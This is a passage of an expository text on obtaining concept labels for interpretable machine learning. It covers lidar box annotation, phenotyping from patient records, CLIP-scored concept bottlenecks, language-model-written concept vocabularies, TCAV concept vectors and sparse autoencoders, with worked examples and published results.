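A lidar sensor sends out laser pulses and times their return. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that comes back after 100 nanoseconds has hit something about 15 metres away. Each return becomes a point with three coordinates, and a full sweep gives a cloud of points in which people have to find the cars and pedestrians.

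The usual label is a 3D box, which takes seven numbers: three for the position of its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for the direction it faces. In *Towards Visual Query Localization in the 3D World* (2026), annotators sketch a rough box in the point cloud and then tighten it in three flat views, from above, the side and the front. The software projects the box onto the matching camera image so they can see whether it fits. Sixteen people did the labelling and revisions, and four more checked the results.

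The projection is simple geometry. Take a point X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead. It appears in the image at

u = u₀ + fX/Z, v = v₀ + fY/Z,

where (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image and f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a point 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right lands 100 pixels right of centre. Once engineers have measured how the sensors sit relative to each other, one box can label the lidar points and the camera pixels together. It can label radar too. Radar gives speed as well as position, but its points are usually too few and too noisy for a person to recognize a cyclist in them, so a common solution is to draw the box with the help of lidar and cameras and then apply it to the radar data.

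How much of the labelling can be automated depends on the concept. *Annotation-Free Detection of Drivable Areas and Curbs Leveraging LiDAR Point Cloud Maps* (2026) describes a method that labels drivable road surface and kerbs without human labellers. The method finds the car's position on a lidar map, retrieves the points that belong to the road, and projects them onto the camera image as training labels. This suits a surface that does not move between drives.

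Labelling mixed traffic still requires human annotators. *DriveOSS* (2026), a dataset that labels individual lidar points instead of boxes, used a network to make the first pass. Annotators then displayed one class at a time, corrected the wrong points using six camera views, and had at least one colleague check each sequence. The network could only assign classes from its own list, so people had to find and mark every other object by hand. Those are often the objects a driving system most needs to detect, because its training has not prepared it for them.

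*AutoExpert* (2025) treats fuller automation of labelling as an open problem. The written guidelines for two well-known driving datasets specify which objects annotators should enclose in 3D boxes, but include no example boxes. People can follow such guidelines, and the project studies whether software can too. Human-drawn boxes also contain systematic errors, which Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) set out to measure and correct in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*.

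### From patient records to hypertension

The counterpart of the sign detector for patient records is the *computable phenotype*, a rule or trained model used to determine from an electronic record whether a patient has a condition. The diabetes algorithms that Doshi-Velez and colleagues cited are examples, and researchers have built phenotypes for many other conditions, including hypertension. *When algorithms infer gender* (Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers gather the relevant entries, combine them into an answer, and compare the answers with a more trusted label.

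A common threshold for hypertension is blood pressure that stays at 140/90 or above. Three kinds of entry bear on the diagnosis, and each can mislead:

- *Diagnosis codes.* I10 is the code for ordinary hypertension in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. A clerk may enter it for a visit at which the doctor was only ruling the condition out, and a busy doctor may never record it.
- *Drugs.* Beta blockers lower blood pressure, but doctors also prescribe them for migraine and irregular heartbeats.
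- *Readings.* Pain or nerves can push one reading above the threshold, while a patient whose treatment works may have no high readings at all.

A researcher might therefore write a rule that flags a patient who has either high readings on at least two days, or both a code and a drug. The alternative is to train a model that weighs the evidence, for example

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = −3 + 2.5 × code + 1.5 × drug + 1.2 × days.

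Here "code" and "drug" are 1 if present and 0 if not, and "days" is the number of days with a high reading. The model flags anyone with p above 0.5. The table shows the results of each method for five invented patients.

| Invented record | Code alone | Rule | Model | Chart review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and drug, no high readings | Yes | Yes | 0.73 | Yes: treatment is working |
| High readings on three days only | No | Yes | 0.65 | Yes: nobody entered the diagnosis |
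| Code only | Yes | No | 0.38 | No: the doctor ruled it out |
| Drug only | No | No | 0.18 | No: the drug was for migraine |
| High readings on two days only | No | Yes | 0.35 | No: the patient was in pain |

The code alone gets three of the five patients right, the rule gets four, and the model gets all five, but the model's weights were invented to fit these patients. A real model would learn its weights from charts that clinicians had already reviewed and labelled, using the same downhill procedure that a network uses to learn to recognize bone spurs in X-rays. Researchers can write a rule without those labels, but they still need them to test it.

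Researchers use rules much like this one. *SHREC* (Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes one for patients in intensive care. A patient counts as having been on an invasive ventilator if they have at least two records of ventilation and at least one record of certain drugs, such as the sedatives given with it. Requiring both guards against a single stray entry. The full set of rules put 10.5% of 159,701 patients in the group that had invasive ventilation and no other breathing support.

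Most of the labour goes into sorting out terms before a rule can be applied. Hospitals record the same treatment under many names, so someone has to decide that "BiPAP/CPAP" means one kind of breathing support and "Hi Flow NC" another. Researchers identified 572 relevant terms for the intensive-care rules. For long Covid, experts had to review 6,569 entries to decide which were relevant to 151 symptoms. A hospital that uses different names may need to repeat the review. Researchers have begun to try language models for this work.

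### Checking a phenotype against the chart

The trusted label usually comes from chart review, in which trained people read the full record, including the doctors' notes. This is slow and expensive, so many teams review only the patients whom the phenotype has flagged. They can then measure the phenotype's precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, but not how many patients it missed.

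Suppose a hypertension rule flags 2,000 of 10,000 patients. Reviewers read 100 randomly chosen flagged charts and find hypertension in 90, so the rule's estimated precision is 90%. The team might stop there. But if reviewers also read 100 unflagged charts and find hypertension in 15, they would estimate 1,200 missed cases among the 8,000 unflagged patients. The rule found an estimated 1,800 cases, so its estimated recall is only 60%.

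Gronsbell and colleagues found this gap when they reviewed 20 studies of phenotypes for gender identity, most of them meant to identify transgender patients for research. Eleven studies reported only precision, seven did a more complete check, and two did none. Gender identity is harder to identify than hypertension because the record has no measurement comparable to a blood pressure reading. But the review includes both studies that used codes alone and studies that combined sources.

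| Study | Evidence used | Compared with | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeVone, veterans | Diagnosis codes | Patients' own reports | 34% | 48% |
| Wolfe, veterans | Codes, hormone prescriptions, changes in recorded sex | Chart review | Not measured | 83% |
| Streed, a Boston clinic | Diagnosis and procedure codes, prescriptions | Patients' own reports | 87% | 89% |

The first study covered 1.5 million veterans and the third covered 52,746 patients. Codes alone missed two thirds of the people they were supposed to find. About half of their flags were wrong, even though the false positive rate rounded to zero, because the people they were supposed to find were rare, as in the sepsis example.

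The combinations did much better, but the extra evidence may not explain all of the difference. The Boston clinic specializes in care for sexual and gender minorities, so its staff probably record the relevant codes more consistently. A larger share of its patients are also transgender, which raises precision by itself. The two studies of veterans are easier to compare because they cover the same health system, but they used different reference standards. Chart reviewers read the same record that the algorithm draws on, so if a doctor wrote down something false, both may repeat the mistake. Patients' own reports avoid that problem for gender identity, but they would be less useful for hypertension, which many people have without knowing it, or for sepsis, because clinicians disagree about what counts as sepsis.

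## The case for letting pretrained models supply the labels

Expert labels are scarce, and most datasets have no concept labels. Models pretrained on very large collections of images and text already connect words to inputs, so an engineer who can describe a concept may not need anyone to label it by hand. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, used this approach to build the first concept bottleneck model for ImageNet, which has over a million training images. Labelling every image by hand for each of the model's 4,505 concepts would take more than 4.5 billion judgements and cost about $180 million at the four cents per label that Kumar and colleagues paid in 2009. The software took at most 20 hours on one graphics processor.

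Machine labels can be worth using even if they are worse than a radiologist's, because the usual alternative is to have no labels. When a better model comes out, engineers can use it to relabel the whole dataset.

### Scoring a phrase against an image

Much of this work relies on CLIP, the vision-language model from the road-sign study. CLIP has two encoders. One turns an image into an embedding, and the other turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length. During pretraining, a program takes a batch of n images with their captions and compares every image with every caption. If s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

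L_i = −ln [exp(s_ii/τ) / (exp(s_i1/τ) + … + exp(s_in/τ))],

where τ is a scaling constant. The loss is small only if the image's own caption scores well above the others in the batch. A matching term compares each caption with all the images.

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, z for the image and t for the phrase:

cos(z, t) = z·t / (|z||t|).

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses three invented ones. Suppose a photograph of a zebra has the embedding (2, 1, 2) and the phrase "black and white stripes" has (1, 2, 2). Their dot product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and each has length 3, so the score is 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89. If "a long trunk" has the embedding (2, −2, 1), its score with the photograph is 4/9, or 0.44.

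The program described earlier, which learned from paired data, needed labelled X-rays to find the weights w for a bone spur. Here the text encoder produces the weights from the words "bone spur", so a new concept needs no new labels.

Similarity scores are useful mainly for comparing images. The 0.44 does not mean that the zebra has a 44% chance of having a trunk, so anyone who wants yes-or-no labels has to choose a cut-off. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one way to do this for chest X-rays. The language model GPT-4o proposed concepts, and a version of CLIP pretrained on chest X-rays scored them. An algorithm then sorted the scores into two clusters, which became "present" and "absent". Such an algorithm produces two clusters even if no X-ray shows the concept, so the researchers first removed any concept whose highest score was below 0.2.

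### Building a bottleneck from the scores

The simplest design feeds the scores straight into a task predictor. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) takes phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "cats have whiskers". On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the model was 60.0% accurate, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary classifier on the same embeddings. A version that learned its concepts from labelled images reached 52.0%, but it had only 170 concepts rather than 527, which may explain the difference. The method requires basing the decision on CLIP's own image embeddings. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialist concepts such as a "blue-whitish veil", a sign of skin cancer.

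Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, had the language model GPT-3 write the concepts and CLIP score them. They tested the system, LaBo, on 11 datasets. With one labelled image per class, it averaged 63.4% accuracy, against 51.7% for a classifier trained directly on the embeddings. With all the training data, the direct classifier was slightly ahead, at 87.4% to 85.7%. What GPT-3 had learned about the classes from text therefore helped most when there were few labelled images.

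Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to use networks other than CLIP, so they added a layer with one unit per concept to an existing network. They recorded CLIP's scores for every training image and adjusted each unit until its outputs followed the same pattern, after which the system no longer needed CLIP. To measure the match, they standardized both sets of numbers, cubed them and took the cosine similarity. Cubing makes a score two standard deviations above the average count eight times as much as a score one above it, so the match depends mostly on the images CLIP scores highest for the concept.

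On the CUB birds, this label-free model identified the species correctly 74.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary network it was built on. This loss of 2.4 percentage points matches that of Koh and colleagues' joint model, which had human concept labels. However, the label-free model's underlying network had already learned to recognize the 200 species from labelled photographs.

A similarity score applies to the whole image and doesn't show where the concept appears. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) instead uses Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a phrase and draws boxes around whatever matches it. The concept label is 1 if at least one box passes a confidence threshold, and 0 otherwise. This produces ordinary paired data, so engineers can train a concept predictor on it with cross-entropy loss, and they can crop images to the boxes to get extra examples. A person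 who doubts a label can look at the box, which is easier than judging whether a similarity score of 0.44 is too high.

However, these labels partly reflect each training image's class, because the researchers asked the detector only about the concepts proposed for that class. If "red belly" is on the list for robins but not for cardinals, every photograph of a cardinal gets a 0 for "red belly", whatever the bird looks like.

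### How a language model proposes the concepts

Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognizing each class, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted several kinds of concept:

- phrases of more than 30 characters;
- phrases too close to a class name, since "lemon" would not explain why an image was classified as a lemon;
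- near-duplicates;
- concepts that scored low on even the best-matching training images;
- concepts that the new layer could not reproduce accurately.

For LaBo, GPT-3 wrote 500 sentences about each class, and another program split the sentences into short phrases. An algorithm then picked 50 phrases per class, favouring phrases that fit few other classes and sets that covered a range of features.

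Language models suggest unusable concepts because they draw on everything people write about a class, much of which is not visible. One of LaBo's top three concepts for the Barberton daisy was "named after the city of barberton". GPT-3 described birds when asked about the flower called bird of paradise. Srivastava and colleagues found "loud music" among the concepts of a label-free model. CLIP will score any photograph for "loud music", and a classifier can use that score if pictures of concerts score high.

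Yang and colleagues had crowdworkers check the concepts that mattered most to LaBo's decisions. On average, 4.8% were not visual, 8.0% made no sense and 10.2% contained unfamiliar words. The workers also looked at the ten images CLIP ranked highest for each concept, and judged that only 14.1% of them showed the concept.

Srivastava and colleagues use a detector, Grounding DINO, to clean up the vocabulary by dropping any concept for which it finds no box anywhere in the dataset. But this can also exclude useful concepts that have no outline, such as how two objects relate.

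More recent work still finds problems with these vocabularies and labels. *AnyBottle* (2026) argues that the vocabularies are larger than the tasks need. Its method adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that best explains the model's current mistakes, and uses fewer concepts to get close to the accuracy of an unrestricted model. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes CLIP's concept labels as noisy and often incomplete. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* found that agreement with human labels varied greatly between datasets.

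### Accuracy with nonsense concepts

High accuracy is poor evidence that the concepts are good. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) replaced the concept vocabulary with random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and then with terms from Roman law. The model still classified over 85% of images correctly on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

This happens because many of these models compute the concepts as weighted sums of the embedding, and the decision as a weighted sum of the concepts. Suppose the embedding has two entries, z₁ and z₂, and two nonsense concepts have the scores u = z₁ + z₂ and v = z₁ − z₂. If the best score for the classifier is 3z₁ + z₂, it can compute that as 2u + v, whatever u and v are called. Srivastava and colleagues proved more generally that if the embedding has d entries, a layer of d or more random "concepts" can reproduce any linear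 classifier exactly. With k concepts, where k is less than d, their upper bound on the average error is proportional to 1 − k/d.

They therefore recommend comparing models that use only about five concepts per class, which limits this effect. The table shows accuracy under that restriction.

| Concept layer | CUB birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 68.9% | 41.5% |
| Label-free | 53.5% | 60.3% |
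| VLG-CBM | 75.8% | 73.2% |

The detector's labels clearly beat random weights on ImageNet. But random weights beat the label-free model on birds and come within seven points of VLG-CBM, probably because the underlying network was trained on the same species. The bird results are therefore weak evidence for either method.

Tapli and colleagues instead put a non-linear step between the embedding and the concepts, so that the two sets of weights can no longer be combined into one. Accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes fell by about 25 points when the concepts were irrelevant, but stayed far above the 1% expected from guessing. The concept names now affect accuracy, but the model can still get a lot of information through irrelevant ones.

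They also proposed a check that needs no training. For each image, a program takes the 100 highest concept scores, converts them into shares p that add up to 1, and computes the entropy, −Σ p ln p. Equal shares give ln 100, or 4.61, and a lower value means a few concepts stand out. On the ImageNet images, GPT-3's concepts averaged 3.66 and Roman law 4.50. On the bird images, the attributes chosen by people averaged 4.31, not much below the 4.49 for Roman law. The vision-language model that produced the scores apparently matched attributes to birds poorly.

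### Reading clinical notes

Much of a patient's record is already text, which a language model can read directly. Schmidt, Ibing and colleagues (2026), in *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing*, compared GPT-4 with hand-written rules on the records of 584 patients with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. Both methods had to find the patient's age at diagnosis and complications including narrowed sections of gut, abnormal passages (fistulas), pockets of pus (abscesses) and any complication around the anus (perianal disease). Diagnosis codes do not record such details reliably, so researchers usually get them by chart review.

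The rules searched each sentence for relevant terms and checked whether they were negated, as in "no sign of a fistula". GPT-4 received a shortened version of the human annotators' instructions, along with three examples. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Finding | Single notes: rules | Single notes: GPT-4 | Whole patients: rules | Whole patients: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing, fistula or abscess | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
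| None of these | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Perianal disease | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No perianal disease | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Age at diagnosis | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

GPT-4 did about as well as the rules on most tasks and better on a few. Writing the prompt took about a day, while the rules for complications took about two months of full-time work and those for age another two weeks. The team still needed people to label notes to develop and test both methods.

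Both methods did worse on whole patients. Each patient had about 85 notes, and a false positive in any one of them can mislabel the patient. The human reviewers had also seen parts of the record that the software did not have, such as endoscopy reports. For 12 patients with known complications, GPT-4 found no mention of the complications in any note. It gave an age at diagnosis for every patient, but 41% of those ages were wrong by more than a year.

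Combining the rules with GPT-4 helped. When the two agreed about a note, the F1 score was 0.97 for the first group of complications and 1.00 for perianal disease. For whole patients, the scores rose only to 0.69 and 0.75. Schmidt and colleagues suggest using the labels to decide which charts people should review first. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so current models may well do better, but no model can find a complication that the notes don't mention.

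Smaller models can run inside a hospital, so it doesn't have to send records to an outside company. Pungitore and colleagues tested three on the intensive-care data described earlier, using one graphics processor. The best of them, Mistral Small, was good at identifying relevant recorded terms, with an AUROC of 0.896. It also did fairly well at identifying patients who had received no breathing support or only one kind, averaging 0.853. For patients who had moved from one kind to another, it averaged 0.604, which is not much better than guessing. It was also slow, taking 27 seconds per patient history, so one pass through the 62,499 distinct histories would take about 20 days.

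### Turning a written definition into a query

A language model can also write the rule, which a database then applies. This is much cheaper for large hospitals, because the model reads one definition instead of millions of notes. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations* (Yan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on published definitions of five conditions, including type 2 diabetes and acute kidney injury. For each definition, each model wrote one query from the full document, one from only its prose and tables, and one from only its diagrams. Two experts scored the 30 queries from 0 to 4 on seven criteria.

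Every query ran after minor fixes, but many did not match the definition. For autoimmune disease, o3 accepted a single diagnosis where the definition required repeated diagnoses over time. Claude Opus 4.1 added autoimmune conditions that were not on the list and left out many that were. It also counted a kidney measurement of exactly three times the patient's normal level where the definition required more than three times. A query with any of these mistakes can still return a plausible list of patients.

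Yan and colleagues concluded that documentation was the main bottleneck. Prose and tables alone worked almost as well as the full document, but both models wrote much worse queries from diagrams alone. Results were best for autoimmune disease, whose document spelled out the logic in a form close to computer code. But failing to read a flowchart is arguably a limitation of the model, and newer models may not share it. The argument about documentation is stronger where a definition leaves out a detail, such as how far back to look for an earlier diagnosis, because even a better model could only guess or ask.

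The experts checked the queries against the written definitions, not against patients' charts, so the study did not measure the queries' recall or precision. A query could follow its definition exactly and still miss many patients.

### Captions as paired data

CLIP can score "black and white stripes" because its pretraining data included pictures whose captions mention stripes. A caption is a loose concept label, since someone has recorded part of what the picture shows. The paired data that Doshi-Velez and colleagues described in 2017 is therefore now in the pretraining set, and engineers can benefit from it without collecting it themselves.

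Models that link images to text are pretrained on very large collections. The biggest versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, learned from LAION-2B, which has about two billion images with text from the web. For medicine, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *BiomedCLIP*, extracted 15,282,336 figure-caption pairs from 4.4 million scientific articles, and *PhenoLIP* (2026) lists a later model trained on 24 million pairs. BiomedCLIP had about 40 times as many pairs as a leading collection of chest X-rays with reports, but less than a hundredth as many as LAION-2B. In a test on pneumonia, BiomedCLIP needed 10% of the labelled X-rays to beat an earlier radiology model that had used all of them.

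Captions leave out much of what a photograph shows. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) compared captions with thorough labels for the same photographs and found that a caption mentioned, on average, 2.7 of the 8.04 main objects. A concept's absence from a caption may only mean that the writer thought it too obvious or too dull to mention, whereas a 0 in a set of concept labels means that someone looked for the concept and did not find it. Captions in scientific papers also leave things out, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that they cover a patient's conditions less fully than clinical reports do.

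In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated how often captions contain four kinds of information that people tend to omit. In LAION-2B, 1.7% of captions gave a count of objects, 0.2% described what came before or after, 0.1% described where things were in relation to each other, and 0.1% mentioned something that was absent. By comparison, the word "black" appeared in 3.2%.

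The models have corresponding gaps, including with negation. When asked to choose which of four attributes an object did *not* have, OpenCLIP models of five sizes were right only 11.5% to 13.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, because they tended to ignore the word "not". Training on more data barely helped. OpenAI's o1, a more capable model from 2024, scored 64.7% on this test and 97.6% on one about the positions of objects. Newer models may do better still, but absence matters a great deal in medicine, where "no bone spur" is itself a finding.

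People will supply the missing information if asked. Only 2 captions in 100 mentioned something absent when Kamath and colleagues gave annotators ordinary captioning instructions, but 52 in 100 did when they explicitly asked for absences. They also fine-tuned a model on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same number of ordinary examples raised it to only 50.7%.

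## The case for finding concepts inside models trained without them

Even when a pretrained model labels the data, someone still has to start with a list of concepts. But a network that predicts well may already distinguish many of the things people have words for, because those distinctions help it predict. In that case, people only have to find the concepts in its embedding instead of teaching them to the network. The bird experiments provide some evidence for this, since Koh and colleagues could read many attributes from a network trained without attribute labels.

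Finding a concept this way can take a few dozen examples, and some methods need no labels at all. Knab and colleagues note that the search happens after training and does not constrain the network, so it does not reduce its accuracy. The search can also find concepts that nobody had thought to list. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the chess program AlphaZero, from which other researchers extracted concepts and taught them to grandmasters.

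### Locating a concept with a few examples

The simplest tool is the *linear probe*, the weighted sum that Koh and colleagues fitted to their ordinary networks. Fitting it leaves the network unchanged. If the probe does well on new examples, the embedding contains information about the concept, but the network may not use that information in its decision.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a way to test whether a model's decision depends on a given concept. To test whether stripes matter to a network that recognizes zebras, for example, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then fits a linear separator between their embeddings. The *concept vector*, v, has length 1 and is perpendicular to the separating boundary, pointing from "not striped" towards "striped".

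The next step is to nudge a zebra photograph's embedding in that direction and see what happens to the zebra score. If h is the part of the network that computes this score from the embedding, the sensitivity to stripes is the slope

S(x) = lim [h(z + εv) − h(z)] / ε = ∇h(z)·v, as ε approaches 0.

Take an invented embedding with three entries, where the gradient ∇h(z) is (2, −1, 1) and v is (0.8, 0, 0.6). Then S is 1.6 + 0 + 0.6 = 2.2, so moving the embedding 0.1 towards "striped" raises the zebra score by about 0.22. Kim and colleagues repeated this for every zebra photograph and reported the share with a positive slope:

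TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs).

TCAV is short for "testing with concept activation vectors". Its score counts only the sign of each effect, so a concept that raises every zebra score by a tiny amount still gets the maximum of 1.

With only 30 pictures, a separator almost always exists, as with the 500 X-rays earlier, so even random images produce a "concept vector". Kim and colleagues therefore refitted each vector, typically 500 times, against different random pictures. A meaningless vector should point in a different direction each time, and its scores should average about 0.5. They kept a concept only if a t-test showed that its average score differed significantly from 0.5. In one layer of an image network, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test.

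Most of the surviving concepts were expected, such as red for fire engines, but others were less welcome. The "female" concept was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network on gender. With just 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, the method also confirmed an earlier suspicion that a network relied on arms to recognize dumbbells.

Kim and colleagues then tested TCAV where they could check independently which concept a network used. They trained networks on pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras with a word printed on each picture, sometimes the wrong one. A network that relied on the words should do badly without them, so the researchers measured each network's accuracy on pictures with no words. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who looked at heat maps of the important pixels identified the more important concept only 52%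 of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

They also examined a network that grades eye damage from diabetes. For the mildest grade, it gave weight to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up, and it often graded mild cases too high. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight. Measuring sensitivity with a concept vector can reveal such a problem, but it does not change the network.

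### Concept vectors in patient records

*Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to the kind of data that Doshi-Velez and colleagues had in mind. It used the intensive care records of 47,296 patients, with 70,770 variables in hourly steps. The network predicted kidney injury within the next 48 hours with an AUROC of 0.80.

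Examples of infection are much harder to identify in hourly patient records than examples of stripes are in pictures, so the researchers wrote rules for choosing them. For infection, they looked for patients who had received any of 18 antimicrobial drugs before a kidney injury, and compared them with similar patients who had a kidney injury without receiving those drugs. They also included kidney injury as a check, because it should obviously matter, and used 161 hospital stays for it. They matched the two groups on characteristics such as age and length of stay so that the vector would not just separate old patients from young ones.

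| Concept | How well a linear separator found it | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | High accuracy | Yes |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers | Lower than for kidney injury | Yes |
| Antibiotics | AUROC 0.69 to 0.73 | Yes |
| Sex | AUROC 0.45 to 0.62 | No |

To test significance, Mincu and colleagues shuffled the labels 1,000 times and checked whether the real separator beat those built from shuffled labels. The antibiotics separator did (p < 0.001), but it was right only 61% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the network contained some trace of the concept, but a doctor could not use this separator to tell which patients had an infection. It also picks out only patients who were treated for one.

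The result for sex would interest an auditor looking for discrimination. Mincu and colleagues found no significant vector for the patient's sex, which the network had not received as an input. They warn against concluding that the network ignores sex, since the examples may have been too varied or the time window wrong. An analyst can also make the opposite mistake by adjusting the examples until a concept appears and reporting only the version that worked.

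### Finding concepts without labels

A probe finds a concept only if someone thinks to look for it. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no such request. It is a small network that takes an embedding z and rewrites it as a list of *features*, h, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild the embedding from that list:

h = ReLU(W_e(z − b) + b_e), and ẑ = W_d h + b.

The first formula is the encoder. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or on to some degree. The second is the decoder, which adds up one direction for each active feature. Training minimizes

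L = |z − ẑ|² + λ(h₁ + … + h_m).

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the embedding, and the second penalizes using many features to do it. Some versions replace the second term with a hard limit, such as 32 active features per input.

For example, suppose an embedding has two entries and the decoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The embedding (1.2, 1.6) can be rebuilt exactly either as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or as twice the third. The penalty is 2.8λ for the first version and 2λ for the second, so training tends toward the version with a single feature. If zebra photographs often have embeddings along (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder will tend to learn a separate feature for whatever they share.

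The example has more features than entries, and so do most real sparse autoencoders. Researchers suspect that networks store far more concepts than their embeddings have entries, by giving the concepts overlapping directions and relying on only a few being present at once. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that without an assumption like sparsity, infinitely many sets of features fit the same embeddings equally well. Even with that assumption, the features may not be ones people have words for.

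### Giving the features names

The autoencoder's features have numbers, such as "feature 2,041", but no names, so someone has to work out what each one responds to. A person can look at the inputs that activate a feature most, but with thousands of features, researchers usually ask a language model instead. De Santis and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activated a feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that did not activate it. They chose half of the second group to look like the first, so that GPT-4.1 had to find the detail that separated them.

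One objection is that a feature's name may be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a language-model feature that picked out Italian examples with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Perhaps the texts that activated it most happened to include Italian scientists. Another feature's name, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English text but not for French. The feature detected the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

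Researchers can score a feature's description by how well it predicts the feature's responses. One language model writes the description from the texts that activate the feature most. A second model, given only the description, predicts how strongly the feature will respond to new texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the description has no predictive value. In *AnyBottle*, the features for classifying news stories averaged 0.33 and those for medical abstracts 0.45. The smaller sets selected by the paper's method averaged 0.47 and 0.53. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for about a quarter of the variation, so even in the selected sets, the descriptions on average left most of the variation in the features' responses unexplained.

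The score also measures prediction in ordinary text, where concepts tend to occur together. If every striped animal in the collection is also black and white, a description that mentions only stripes will score well for a feature that responds to colour. More recent naming programs generate or edit images to tell such concepts apart. *AnyBottle* says this takes too many resources for a full set of features but is feasible for a few dozen, and recommends that a person still check the names.

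### Sparse features compared with probes

If sparse autoencoders isolate a network's concepts, a detector built from their features should need fewer examples than one built from the raw embedding. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by giving both kinds of detector the same labels on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball. They also made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer rare, flipping up to half the labels, or testing on a different kind of text.

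The sparse features gave no average advantage in any of these conditions. Under normal conditions, they beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of the tasks. An earlier study had found a small advantage when the detector could use features from every word of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every word.

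The features were still useful for exploring. One of them separated text by ChatGPT from text by people fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.82, and responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. Nobody had listed "ends in a full stop" as a concept. The researchers could have made the same discovery with an ordinary probe, but only after running it over a large collection of text.

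A single feature often captures less than a probe does. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe on data from a particle detector predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no individual sparse feature passed the tests for that concept. This is not surprising, because the probe used labels and could combine all 256 entries of the embedding. Still, an engineer who looked only at the features might have concluded that the information was missing.

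*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoder features with the attributes that people recorded for the CUB birds. It allowed up to three features to represent one attribute, because an autoencoder might split "striped belly" into a feature for stripes and one for bellies. This improved the match, but every autoencoder still did much worse than a linear probe.

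They also tested whether a matching feature responds to the attribute itself or to something that accompanies it. They used an image generator to change one attribute in each photograph, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, and discarded 130 pairs in which the edit had gone wrong, leaving 2,933. For one common design, adding more features improved the match with the human labels but made the response to the edits much worse. A larger list offers more chances to find a feature that happens to agree with the labels. On the bird data, two existing interpretability scores barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, and a third was higher for the untrained ones.

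Better training might fix some of this. Barin-Pacela and colleagues created artificial data with known concepts and tested on combinations of them that had not appeared in training. A slower method that searches for the best features separately for each input recovered the concepts almost perfectly when it had the true directions. It failed with the directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned, because many of them were far from the true ones.

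Their argument also suggests that linear probes have limits. For a network with a million concepts, of which 100 are present at a time, they estimate that a non-linear method needs an embedding of about 920 entries to recover them, and a linear one about 20,000. A language model's embedding often has around 4,000, so it may contain some concepts that a linear probe can't recover. For now, though, the probe is the better choice if people know which concept they want and have some labels. The stronger argument for sparse autoencoders is that they can propose concepts when there is no list.

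### Building a bottleneck from a network's own features

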